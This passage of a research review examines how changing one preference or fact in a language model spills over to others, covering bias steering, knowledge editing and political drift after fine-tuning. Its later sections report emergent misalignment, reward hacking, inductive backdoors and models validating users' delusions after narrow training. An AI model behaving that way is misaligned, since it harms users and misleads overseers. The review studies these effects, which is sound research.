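where r is the expected return, s its standard deviation and γ the aversion to risk. One of their examples sets a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% against a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. At γ = 3, this formula values them at 0.035 and 0.060, so the chooser takes the riskier one. At γ = 6, the values are 0.020 and 0, and the choice flips. A single change to γ fixes what should happen to every other pair of investments as well.

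Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open-weight model to preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. This shows that training can install a utility function with the intended structure. The training taught the whole formula rather than changing the value of one investment, so the result is weaker evidence about spillover to the others.

In their tests, unedited models ranked investments consistently, but adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Structural predictions depend on the strength of preferences as well as their order, so when two options are close in value, this instability could be mistaken for spillover.

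Yamin and colleagues used a prompt to change a model's costs, and predicted the effect before looking at the result. They first inferred the costs implied by the model's ordinary medical decisions. They then calculated how much those decisions would improve, judged by a new set of costs, if the model adopted the new costs but kept its own estimates of how likely each illness was. After a prompt stated the new costs, the predicted and actual improvements correlated at 0.56.

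Replacing the requested costs with those implied by the models' new decisions raised the correlation to 0.91. That figure is partly circular, as in the test with added probabilities, but the increase still suggests that much of the error came from models adopting the requested costs imperfectly, and less from the expected-cost formula. Even with the re-estimated costs, though, the formula matched only 74 to 77% of the models' individual decisions after the prompt.

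## Does changing how a model values one country or social group affect the others?

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o values American lives well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. A developer correcting this would want to raise the value of American lives without changing the relative values of lives in all the other countries.

The closest experiments try to reduce one social bias and then check the model for others. Most of them measure how much a model relies on stereotypes, not how much it values a group, so they provide only indirect evidence.

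### Steering against one bias

In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet along each of 29 sparse-autoencoder features linked to social bias or political ideology. They then tested it on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions covering nine social categories, such as age, disability and religion. In one BBQ question, two parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher. The model has to name the good teacher or answer that it can't be determined.

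Turning up a "gender bias awareness" feature raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. The rise in age bias probably didn't come from general damage to the model, because the researchers kept to steering strengths that left its general knowledge mostly intact.

Political answers showed a similar pattern. An anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points and the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6. A feature about immigration itself raised anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points. Americans' opinions on abortion and immigration tend to go together, even though the subjects are different, so a shared left–right factor would explain the result. The result would also make sense if the model had begun to play a conservative.

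Steering with two features, one for neutrality and one for considering several perspectives, tended to lower the bias scores in all nine categories. This may be because it made the model more likely to answer that there isn't enough information, which is the correct answer to half of BBQ's questions. The measurements were noisy, with ten answers per question, and the steering applied to the whole prompt, so it could not target only the words for one group.

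### Training on gender alone

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used DPO to train three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 3,847 of BBQ's gender questions. Half of these questions were ambiguous, so the right answer was "not answerable" or an equivalent. The other half included enough facts to answer the question, such as a female teacher's bad reviews. They then tested the models on held-out gender questions and on nine untargeted categories, including questions about transgender people.

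On all questions combined, accuracy rose in every category for every model. On the ambiguous questions alone, it fell in 8 of the 27 combinations of model and untargeted category, significantly so in 5 of them. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the categories.

| Category | Mistral 7B, ambiguous | Mistral 7B, clear | Llama 3.1 8B, ambiguous | Llama 3.1 8B, clear | Qwen 2.5 7B, ambiguous | Qwen 2.5 7B, clear |
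|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (target) | +10.8 | +29.6 | +19.8 | +10.6 | +0.6 | +8.1 |
| Transgender identity | +4.4 | +23.4 | +3.9 | +19.0 | +0.7 | +3.2 |
| Race or ethnicity | +6.6 | +25.5 | +11.6 | +3.5 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Disability | +2.2 | +26.7 | −4.0 | +9.1 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | +25.1 | −14.3 | +20.3 | −2.4 | +8.8 |

(The paper prints a gain of 13.7 points for Qwen on ambiguous transgender questions, but its combined totals imply 0.7.)

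After training, all three models did better on questions about physical appearance when the facts settled the answer and worse when they didn't. The simplest explanation is that training made the models more willing to name someone. That may not be prejudice, because the study measured only accuracy, which would fall just as much if a model guessed at random between a heavier and a thinner person as if it always blamed the heavier one.

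The semantic account fits these results poorly. Questions about transgender people are presumably the closest in meaning to the gender questions, yet in all three models, accuracy on the ambiguous ones improved less than accuracy on ambiguous questions about race. The two categories started at similar accuracy in each model, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the difference.

It is also unclear how much of the spillover comes from gender and how much from practising the answer format, because the study had no control model trained on an unrelated subject. Mistral gave 4 to 11% more answers in the required form after training. Because the accuracy figures leave out invalid answers, its scores before and after training cover slightly different questions. Qwen answered almost everything in the right form from the start, and its drop on physical appearance was only 2.4 points.

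### Four methods, four biases

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, compared four methods on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. One was a prompt telling the model to avoid a bias. Two removed a bias direction from the activations, either at one late layer or at the last five. The fourth, BiasEdit, made a small change to the model's weights. They aimed each method at gender, race, religion and profession in turn and tested the model on all four, which gave 160 experiments and 480 off-target tests.

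The tests came from StereoSet, which gives a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three ways to continue. One continuation fits a stereotype (he doesn't speak English), one goes against it (he went to college and is a teacher), and one is irrelevant. Let S be the percentage of cases in which the model finds the stereotype more probable than its opposite, and L the percentage in which it prefers at least one of those two to the irrelevant sentence. The combined score is

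L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

so a coherent model with no leaning either way scores 100.

The combined score for the target improved significantly in only 20.6% of experiments, while off-target scores got significantly worse in 31.5% of tests. These worse scores don't necessarily mean that the edits increased other biases, because the combined score also falls when a model becomes less coherent. Suppose an edit cuts S from 60 to 55, which makes the model less biased, and L from 90 to 75, which makes it less coherent. The combined score drops from 72 to 67.5. Coherence fell on average in seven of the ten models, mostly the smaller ones.

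The average changes also suggest general damage. The profession score fell by 3.16 points when profession was the target and by 3.20 points when race was, but these figures should have differed if the edits were specific. Subtracting the average for each measured category, as Abootorabi and colleagues did for values, would show how much of the spillover depends on the target. Religion had the largest side effects, good and bad, but it had only 78 test items, so one changed answer moves S by 1.3 points.

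Even so, the study is more useful than the many that never check for side effects. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) made a separate steering vector for each of eight BBQ categories in Mistral 7B. The vectors raised accuracy by 12.8 points on average, but the researchers tested each one only on its own category and left the effects on other categories for future work.

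### Pushing toward each group in turn

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) studied choices closer to Mazeika's exchange rates. They asked models from five families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two groups, each with one to ten people, to save from death. The pairs were American and Nigerian, young and old, poor and rich, male and female, and left- and right-handed.

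They then added a cue in favour of one group, such as "I personally would prefer to save" its members, and in a separate run used the same cue in favour of the other group. They used seven types of cue, including a survey result, an emotional appeal and three examples of earlier choices. For each run, they measured how far the log-odds of choosing the favoured group moved from the no-cue baseline.

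In the worked example, a model saves the young 60% of the time. A cue for the young raises this to 80%, and a cue for the old lowers it only to 55%. The shifts in log-odds are ln(4) − ln(1.5) = 0.98 toward the young and 0.20 toward the old, so the same sentence has about five times as much effect when it favors the young.

Cues changed the choice rate by 15 points on average, compared with 1.1 points between two runs of the same baseline. In 44% of cases where a model had shown no detectable preference at baseline, cues shifted its choices significantly more in one direction than in the other.

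Nationality shows how averages can hide this. Across all models and cues, the models saved the Nigerians 56% of the time at baseline, 66% after a cue for Nigerians and 45% after a cue for Americans, which looks symmetrical. But in individual cases, the two shifts differed by an average of 0.65 in log-odds, nearly as much as a typical shift (0.78). The 56% baseline is also far from the inequality in GPT-4o. Neither group ever had more than ten people, so a model that valued one Nigerian as much as ten Americans would save the Nigerians in almost every pair.

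Some cues backfired, with 17.7% of the significant effects going against the cue. When a model already preferred one group, this rate was 26.1% for cues pushing away from that group and 13.1% for cues pushing toward it. A developer correcting an unfair preference would therefore be using the kind of cue that backfires more often. Cues also backfired in a small pilot where GPT-5.2 chose which queue of visa applicants to process first. It picked people affiliated with a Christian parish over people affiliated with an Islamic centre 89% of the time. Adding a note that the office had usually put the parish group first cut the parish group's share to 11%, and the matching note for the Islamic group raised it to 98%.

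Overcorrection may be one cause of backfiring, since models that shifted against the cue often discussed discrimination or fairness in their written reasoning. Backfiring also depended heavily on the model. When the models answered without reasoning, 75% of GPT-5.2's significant shifts in the life-saving task went against the cue, compared with 3% of DeepSeek's.

The asymmetry means that a prompt doesn't simply add a fixed amount to a group's utility. If it did, the cue for Americans and the cue for Nigerians would shift the log-odds by roughly equal amounts in opposite directions. A developer therefore can't work out how strong a correction should be from the size of the baseline bias, which explained at most 17% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry. They also can't assume that a prompt tested on one country will work for the rest, or that an opposite prompt will undo an edit that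 went too far.

These experiments used prompts, and training might have different effects. A model can recognise a sentence in the prompt as an attempt to influence it and resist. Training changes the parameters instead, but its effects could still be asymmetric for other reasons.

### Losing ground and losing value

If a cue for Americans makes a model save Nigerians less often, the model may value American lives more or Nigerian lives less, and only the second change would be spillover. The audit compared the two groups only with each other, so it can't distinguish these cases. Blandfort and colleagues point out that their measure could track how cues shift exchange rates, but an exchange rate between two groups has the same limitation.

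The debiasing studies avoid part of this problem, because a change in a model's answers about gender can't arithmetically cause a change in its answers about religion. But their benchmarks don't measure how much a model values people. StereoSet compares two statements about the same person, and BBQ tests which person a model thinks fits a description. A model could become less likely to assume that an old man forgot an appointment without valuing his life any more or less.

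In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B accept or reject fictional university and job applicants whose names suggested a race. The models judged each applicant separately, so one group's acceptance rate could fall without any other group's rising. The design can therefore separate how a model treats a group from how it treats that group relative to others. To measure bias, Nguyen and Tan compared the decisions on identical qualifications under names from four racial groups. Their score is 0 if all four groups get the same answer and 50 if two are always accepted and two always rejected.

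The gap between groups would have been misleading on its own here, because telling the models not to discriminate also changed how many applicants they accepted. When the researchers gave Gemma this instruction, its bias score for admissions rose from 13.5 to 19.6, and its average acceptance rate dropped from about 55% to 30%. Llama's bias score fell from 14.2 to 0.9 after the same instruction, but it was then accepting nearly everyone.

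Changing the activations worked better. The researchers found a part of Gemma's activations that encoded the applicant's race and replaced its contents with the average over many applicants. This cut the bias score by 37 to 57%. The part they found for admissions also worked for hiring, but it could fail when they changed the wording of the admissions prompt. This edit removes the differences between all four groups at once, so it doesn't show what happens to three groups when someone raises the value of the fourth.

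Even with individual yes-or-no decisions, a drop in acceptance for every group could mean either that the model values all the applicants less or that it has become more willing to reject people in general. Comparing each group with several unrelated outcomes, such as sums of money, would show which.

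## What happens to other preferences when one preference is trained into a model?

To study how a trained change spreads, researchers started with facts, which are simpler than preferences because logic determines what else should change. If a model learns that the footballer Lionel Messi has joined a new team, it should also update the league he plays in, but not his date of birth.

### Edited facts

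*Knowledge editing* replaces one fact in a model, usually through a small change to its parameters. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark of several thousand edits with questions about the facts related to each one. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should name Prince as the brother's sibling. It should also include the brother when asked about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, and it should still correctly name Prince's mother.

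The researchers tried three editing methods on models with up to 20 billion parameters. Average accuracy was just 38 to 66%, even though they counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer beforehand. In a sample of 200 failures on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, edited with a method called ROME, the model gave the old answer only about a fifth of the time. Otherwise it avoided answering or said something wrong or irrelevant.

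Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", scored 29 points higher than ROME, which edits the model's parameters, on the same model. This makes sense if a model can reason from a fact it has just read, while a parameter change mostly makes one answer more likely. If values behave like facts, telling a model to value a prize more should work better than training at also raising the value it places on a lottery ticket for that prize.

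Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for what determines whether a change spreads. They used *gradients*. The gradient for an answer is a list that gives, for each parameter, how much a small change in it would raise the probability of that answer. For two facts x and y, they computed

similarity = cos( ∇P(answer to x), ∇P(answer to y) )

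where ∇P is the gradient and cos is cosine similarity. When the similarity is high, a parameter change that makes one answer more likely tends to do the same for the other. The earlier calculation for horses and ponies is a special case, because the gradient of a linear probe is just the activations. Across two models and two editing methods, this similarity correlated with successful spread at up to 0.85.

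Gradient similarity also helps to explain some absurd results. After an edit that made the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The statement and its negation had very similar gradients, so raising the probability of one raised the other. If values behaved the same way, training a model to value a fall in poverty more highly would also make it value a rise in poverty more highly. In a Chinese–English model, however, edits in one language hardly carried over to the other, and the gradients had almost nothing in common. A fact and its translation mean the same thing, so spillover here depended on how the model stored the fact and not on its meaning.

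The correlation of 0.85 may overstate the relationship. The data fell into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, and a gap between clusters can produce a high correlation by itself. For facts that should have stayed the same, which matter most to anyone worried about side effects, gradient similarity had no significant relation to how much they changed.

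The problem remains unsolved in 2026. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editing methods on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. On average, the methods changed about 63% of the facts that should have changed, but also about 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, their own method raised accuracy on logical consequences from 63.1% with the best earlier method to 72.1%, and accuracy on facts about the same subject that the edit should not affect from 58.7% to 72.4%.

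The method uses logical rules to help list an edit's consequences in advance, with a new answer planned for each. A developer could do the same with values by working out which lottery tickets and quantities should change and training the model on those changes together with the target. That might produce consistent values, but it would not show whether the model had linked them itself.

### Ninety-nine favourite teams

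Liking a particular football team doesn't logically imply any view on abortion. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) tested whether training a model to prefer certain teams also changes its political views. He trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on answers to the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy was trained on 98 answers that named teams from coastal US states, and the other on 99 that named teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative.

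He then asked the models to rate nine subjects from 0 to 9, including abortion, immigration and the two main US parties, and recorded the probability of each digit. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single digit for eight of the nine subjects. Both trained copies spread their answers much more widely, in similar ways. Both became more favourable to gun rights, usually a conservative position, and to abortion, usually a liberal one. Both also sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original model had almost always answered 9.

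The two copies were trained to prefer different teams but changed in similar ways, so the choice of team probably explains little of the change. Both were trained on a question of taste with a blunt answer. Terry suggests that this may have taught them to express opinions at all, since the original model usually denied having any. Hunter and colleagues found that models drift toward the base model after many kinds of fine-tuning, and this drift would have a similar effect.

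Another possibility is that the training damaged the copies. When Terry asked them to explain their most surprising ratings, they sometimes defended the ratings, but at other times contradicted them, took them back or wrote nonsense. The Southern copy's explanations for rating gay marriage at 1 included both "My response should have been a 9" and a statement that marriage equality is a human right. A third copy trained on something like favourite colours would have helped to separate these possibilities.

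The result is only weak evidence against the persona account. The model couldn't have encountered a fan with a hundred favourite teams in its training data, and some states are both Southern and coastal, so the two lists may overlap.

### Politics learned from economics

Two studies from workshops at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, used training data that expressed views more fully. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a view. The first, training on liberal or conservative conversations, shifted the models' answers most on direct political questions and less on questions further away in meaning, as the semantic account predicts. But it also changed how the models did on a practical task that tested for gender bias.

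The second used documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis, written to look like the text models first learn from. Training on them changed the sentiment of the model's answers on those subjects, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour on practical tasks. Under the persona account, this may be because documents only describe the world, while conversations show how the assistant talks. But the subjects also differed, and an opinion about overdiagnosis may be connected to fewer other preferences than a party allegiance is.

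The other study, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026), trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. The answers were written in right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced versions, all in dry academic prose. A language model then scored the political lean of GPT-4.1's answers to about 500 prompts on other subjects.

The right-leaning data shifted the average score by 0.19 to the right, and the left-leaning data shifted it by 0.17 to the left. The shifts were largest on ideological subjects such as criminal justice, but also appeared on everyday ones such as holiday plans. Answers to questions like whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing hardly changed. Even the balanced economics data moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right.

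The strongest evidence that a shared factor was involved comes from another copy of the model, which Graham and colleagues trained on just 50 workplace questions about topics such as hiring and conflict resolution. The training answers stressed systemic causes and the affected employee's point of view. This copy moved left about 90% as far as the one trained on left-leaning economics, with almost the same pattern across subjects. If spillover depended on similarity to the training topic, the two copies should have shown different patterns.

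One result does favour the semantic account. The researchers asked 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. Models trained on right-leaning data preferred right, clockwise and starboard, while those trained on left-leaning data preferred left and anticlockwise. A conservative character would have no reason to prefer clockwise, so this spillover presumably came from the word "right". It did not extend to east and west, and the researchers say it may be shallow.

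Part of the change may have come from the model becoming more willing to go along with prompts, rather than from a shift in ideology. The team also wrote 85 prompts that probed for hard-right views and 85 that probed for hard-left ones, many of which pushed for extreme answers, and scored how extreme the model's answers were from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.09 on the hard-right prompts and 0.11 on the hard-left ones. After right-leaning economics training, it scored 0.28 and 0.31, so its answers to the hard-left prompts were at least as extreme as its answers to the hard-right ones.

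Still, when eight open questions simply asked for its opinion of some group of people, the copy trained on right-leaning economics made extreme statements 28% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-4.1. The broad shifts also appeared in checks that used no judge. On a set of public opinion questions, the partisan score moved from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-leaning training and to +0.07 after left-leaning training. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the average shifts were smaller but in the same directions, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

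Putting five training examples in the prompt of an unedited model reproduced most of the shift on economics. On other subjects, the examples moved the model in the same direction as training but usually by much less, and examples from the right-leaning set had little effect on most of these subjects. The opposite happened with facts, where a prompt spread a change further than editing the parameters did. This may be because working out the consequences of a fact requires reasoning, which a prompt allows, while expressing extreme opinions requires overriding earlier safety training, which a prompt rarely does.

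### Unpopular tastes

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour after narrow training. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the original experiment, in which GPT-4o learned to insert security holes into code without telling the user, and then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The next case, a taste in music, is more relevant to editing ordinary preferences because, unlike insecure code, it is not harmful in itself.

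Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, started from the observation that models misaligned by training on medical disinformation, lies or reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) tended to state unpopular tastes in art, music and atmosphere. To test whether training on unpopular tastes could in turn cause misalignment, he trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular answers to open questions about taste. None of the data mentioned harm. On the questions from the original insecure-code study, the model then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on average.

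The main control trained the model on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and just as forcefully. It produced notably less misalignment, so learning to state opinions does not explain the effect by itself, though it may explain the result of Terry's experiment. Training on unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the answers were longer and included an explanation, and when they expressed the preference mildly. The results also held for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

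The semantic account explains this result poorly, because liking an unpopular style of building has nothing to do with giving harmful advice. Two other accounts explain it better. On the persona account, someone who answers every question of taste perversely is probably trying to provoke, and might well give cruel advice too. On the general good-bad account, training the model to prefer "bad" music pushes it toward the bad end of a dimension that it also uses for morality. Cho and colleagues' finding that moral content distorts ratings of grammar and price makes this account more plausible.

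Readers of Woodruff's write-up proposed experiments that could decide between the persona account and the good-bad account. One was to have the model admit its unpopular tastes with embarrassment. An embarrassed fan of a bad band is probably just honest, so the persona account predicts little misbehaviour, while the good-bad account predicts about as much as before. The mildly expressed answers are a step towards this test, but they aren't apologetic. Another reader asked whether the model had learned to say evil things or just unpopular ones, and suggested testing it on opinions that are unpopular but harmless, such as doubts about the advice to follow one's passion.

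Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found emergent misalignment in further settings, including reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. They also identified internal features that correspond to personas and control the misalignment. This supports the persona account for harmful training data. One of Woodruff's readers also asked whether the same features respond to a taste for unpopular music.

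### Why a model learns a character and not an exception

Training a model to give odd answers about birds can also change its answers about other topics, even though a change limited to birds would fit the training data equally well. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 208 examples that answered requests for a bird species with a nineteenth-century name. The model then gave an outdated number of US states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Training on the old German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia made the model answer as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s.

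Their explanation compares three hypotheses about the assistant. It could be the usual modern assistant, a nineteenth-century speaker, or a modern assistant that turns Victorian only when naming birds. Training favours a hypothesis in proportion to

(how well it predicts the data) × (how likely it was beforehand)

Suppose the modern assistant gives an old bird name 1% of the time, while the Victorian and the bird-only exception each give one half the time. Suppose also that the Victorian starts out 10,000 times less likely than the modern assistant, and the exception a million times less likely. After four old bird names, the Victorian is about 600 times as likely as the modern assistant. The exception is still 100 times less likely than the Victorian, and more old bird names won't change that because the two predict the same bird names.

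The argument therefore depends on the exception being less likely at the start. Betley, Cocola and colleagues give two reasons why it might be. The model's original training text contained many nineteenth-century speakers but presumably none who were Victorian only about birds. Earlier research on harmful medical advice also found that a model needs larger parameter changes to learn a narrow version of the misbehaviour than a broad one. Betley and colleagues call this an after-the-fact explanation, and they have no general method for predicting how a new dataset will affect a model.

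The same arithmetic suggests adding examples on other subjects, answered normally, which would be evidence against the Victorian but not against the exception. If the Victorian gives a modern answer to such a question 1% of the time and the exception 99%, two of these examples would make the exception about 98 times as likely as the Victorian. Graham and colleagues tried something similar by mixing their economics data with an equal amount of ordinary helpful answers. After right-leaning training, a significant shift remained in only 2 of 10 subjects. After left-leaning training, it remained in all 10, at about half its former size. Training evidently doesn't rule out the broader hypothesis as easily as the calculation does, perhaps because ordinary answers seldom touch on politics and so give little evidence about which character is speaking.

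In the experiment closest to editing one preference, researchers trained a model to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish. The model then gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. When the researchers compared its sparse-autoencoder features before and after training, they found increases in features related to Israel in general, but not in features related to Israeli food.

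This result could mean that the model took on an Israeli character, but a shared factor for everything connected with Israel would produce the same answers. The researchers use "persona" loosely, for a set of behaviours united by a common assumption, which makes a persona hard to distinguish from a factor. Either way, training a taste into a model can also give it a political allegiance when every example points to one country. Terry's lists of teams had no such common source, which may be why their effects had no clear direction.

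### The same advice in two voices

One way to separate the persona account from the semantic one is to keep the training data's content and change who seems to be speaking. Graham and colleagues did this with 100 questions about food safety. One dataset gave accurate scientific answers. Another gave the same content in the voice of a glossy wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. A third gave false, pseudoscientific answers. A judge then scored the models' answers on other subjects from sceptical to credulous. The table shows the original GPT-4.1's score and the change after each kind of training.

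| Subject | Original score | Accurate, scientific voice | Accurate, wellness voice | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | −0.06 | +0.49 | +0.88 |
| Science | 0.06 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.90 |
| Hiring | 0.16 | −0.12 | +0.47 | +0.79 |
| Architecture | 0.24 | −0.18 | +0.55 | +0.73 |
| Unrelated control questions | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

The same food safety advice moved the model in opposite directions depending on whether it was written in the voice of a wellness writer or a food scientist. Similarity of subject can't explain the difference, but the two writers plausibly hold different views on health, which could. Closeness to food safety doesn't explain the pattern either, since the wellness column moved the model's preferences about architecture more than those about health.

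Scores on the control questions moved by 0.27 in the wellness column, which suggests that the judge was partly scoring the style of the answers. The results of a second test are harder to explain this way. When users expressed dangerous delusions, the original model scored 0.74 for pushing back. The score fell to 0.58 after training on accurate advice in the wellness voice, and to 0.10 after training on false advice. For example, the original model corrected the claim that a 5G tower was causing someone intrusive thoughts, but the wellness-trained model sympathised instead.

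Voice also mattered in the economics experiment, where the political shifts became weaker when the researchers rewrote the same answers in ChatGPT's usual style. The persona account predicts this, since answers in the assistant's own voice give less reason to infer a different speaker. However, these answers are also less surprising to the model, so training on them may change its parameters less, and any account would then predict less spillover.

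Graham and colleagues also remark that the models seem to take on specific personas instead of becoming purely right-wing, though the researchers don't know the mechanism. A model trained to be a snob about classical music gave right-leaning answers on taboo subjects such as race and transgender people, but left-leaning ones on the environment. The model trained on right-leaning economics engaged with racial theories presented in academic language, but resisted conspiracy theories. A single political factor would have moved all of these opinions the same way. However, these patterns are the researchers' impressions from reading answers, and they had no separate prediction of what a snobbish music professor thinks about the environment.

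A stricter test would keep the trained answers word for word and change only the reason for giving them. Evidence of this kind exists for harmful behaviour. Marks and colleagues noted that training a model to write insecure code does little harm to its character when the user has asked for such code. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, an online essay, cites a similar result from Anthropic's research on reward hacking, where telling the model that the data are bad can stop the behaviour from spreading. The essay concludes that the model infers a role from the context, and that the data don't simply corrupt its parameters.

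To adapt the test to an ordinary preference, researchers could train two copies of a model to choose a horse over everything else. The first copy would be trained on prompts in which the chooser wants company, and the second on prompts in which horses hold their price. If the first copy then valued a dog more and the second valued a gold bar more, the model would have learned from the reason as well as the choice. If the values changed only because horses and dogs are similar, the change would be the same in both copies.

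### Training hundreds of values at once

None of these studies fitted utilities before and after training. Mazeika's group did retrain a model on choices between outcomes, but they changed hundreds of values at once. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot to deliberate on public questions. They simulated the assembly with the larger Llama-3.3-70B, which generated votes between two outcomes for six citizens per question, with profiles drawn from US census data.

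Training then adjusted the smaller model's probabilities of answering "A" or "B" to match each option's share of the votes. If four of the six citizens preferred a kayak to a horse, the target probability for the kayak was 0.67. A penalty on changes to activations protected the model's general abilities but didn't directly constrain any other preference.

The data covered 373 outcomes and 12,746 pairs, with 10,196 pairs used for training and the rest for testing. On the test pairs, the model's choices agreed with the assembly's majority 73.2% of the time before training and 90.6% afterwards, so training removed about two-thirds of the disagreements. With only six voters, some majorities must have arisen by chance, so perfect agreement was not possible.

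This shows that the training carried over to unseen choices, but not necessarily to unseen outcomes. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training pairs on average, so if the split was random, nearly every outcome in the test set also appeared in training. A model that learned 373 unrelated utilities could therefore do well on the test.

The model's open-ended answers matched its highest-utility outcome 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards, so the new preferences carried over to questions in a different format, though slightly less than the old ones had. The model's political bias also became visibly smaller, which the researchers take as evidence of generalisation. The reduction would count as spillover only for policies that were not among the 373 outcomes.

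Researchers could run a real test on the same data by training on 300 of the outcomes and holding back the other 73, which leaves 2,628 pairs that contain no trained outcome. If agreement with the assembly rose on those pairs too, they could check whether the outcomes that changed most were those closest in meaning to the trained outcomes or those that a shared political factor would predict.
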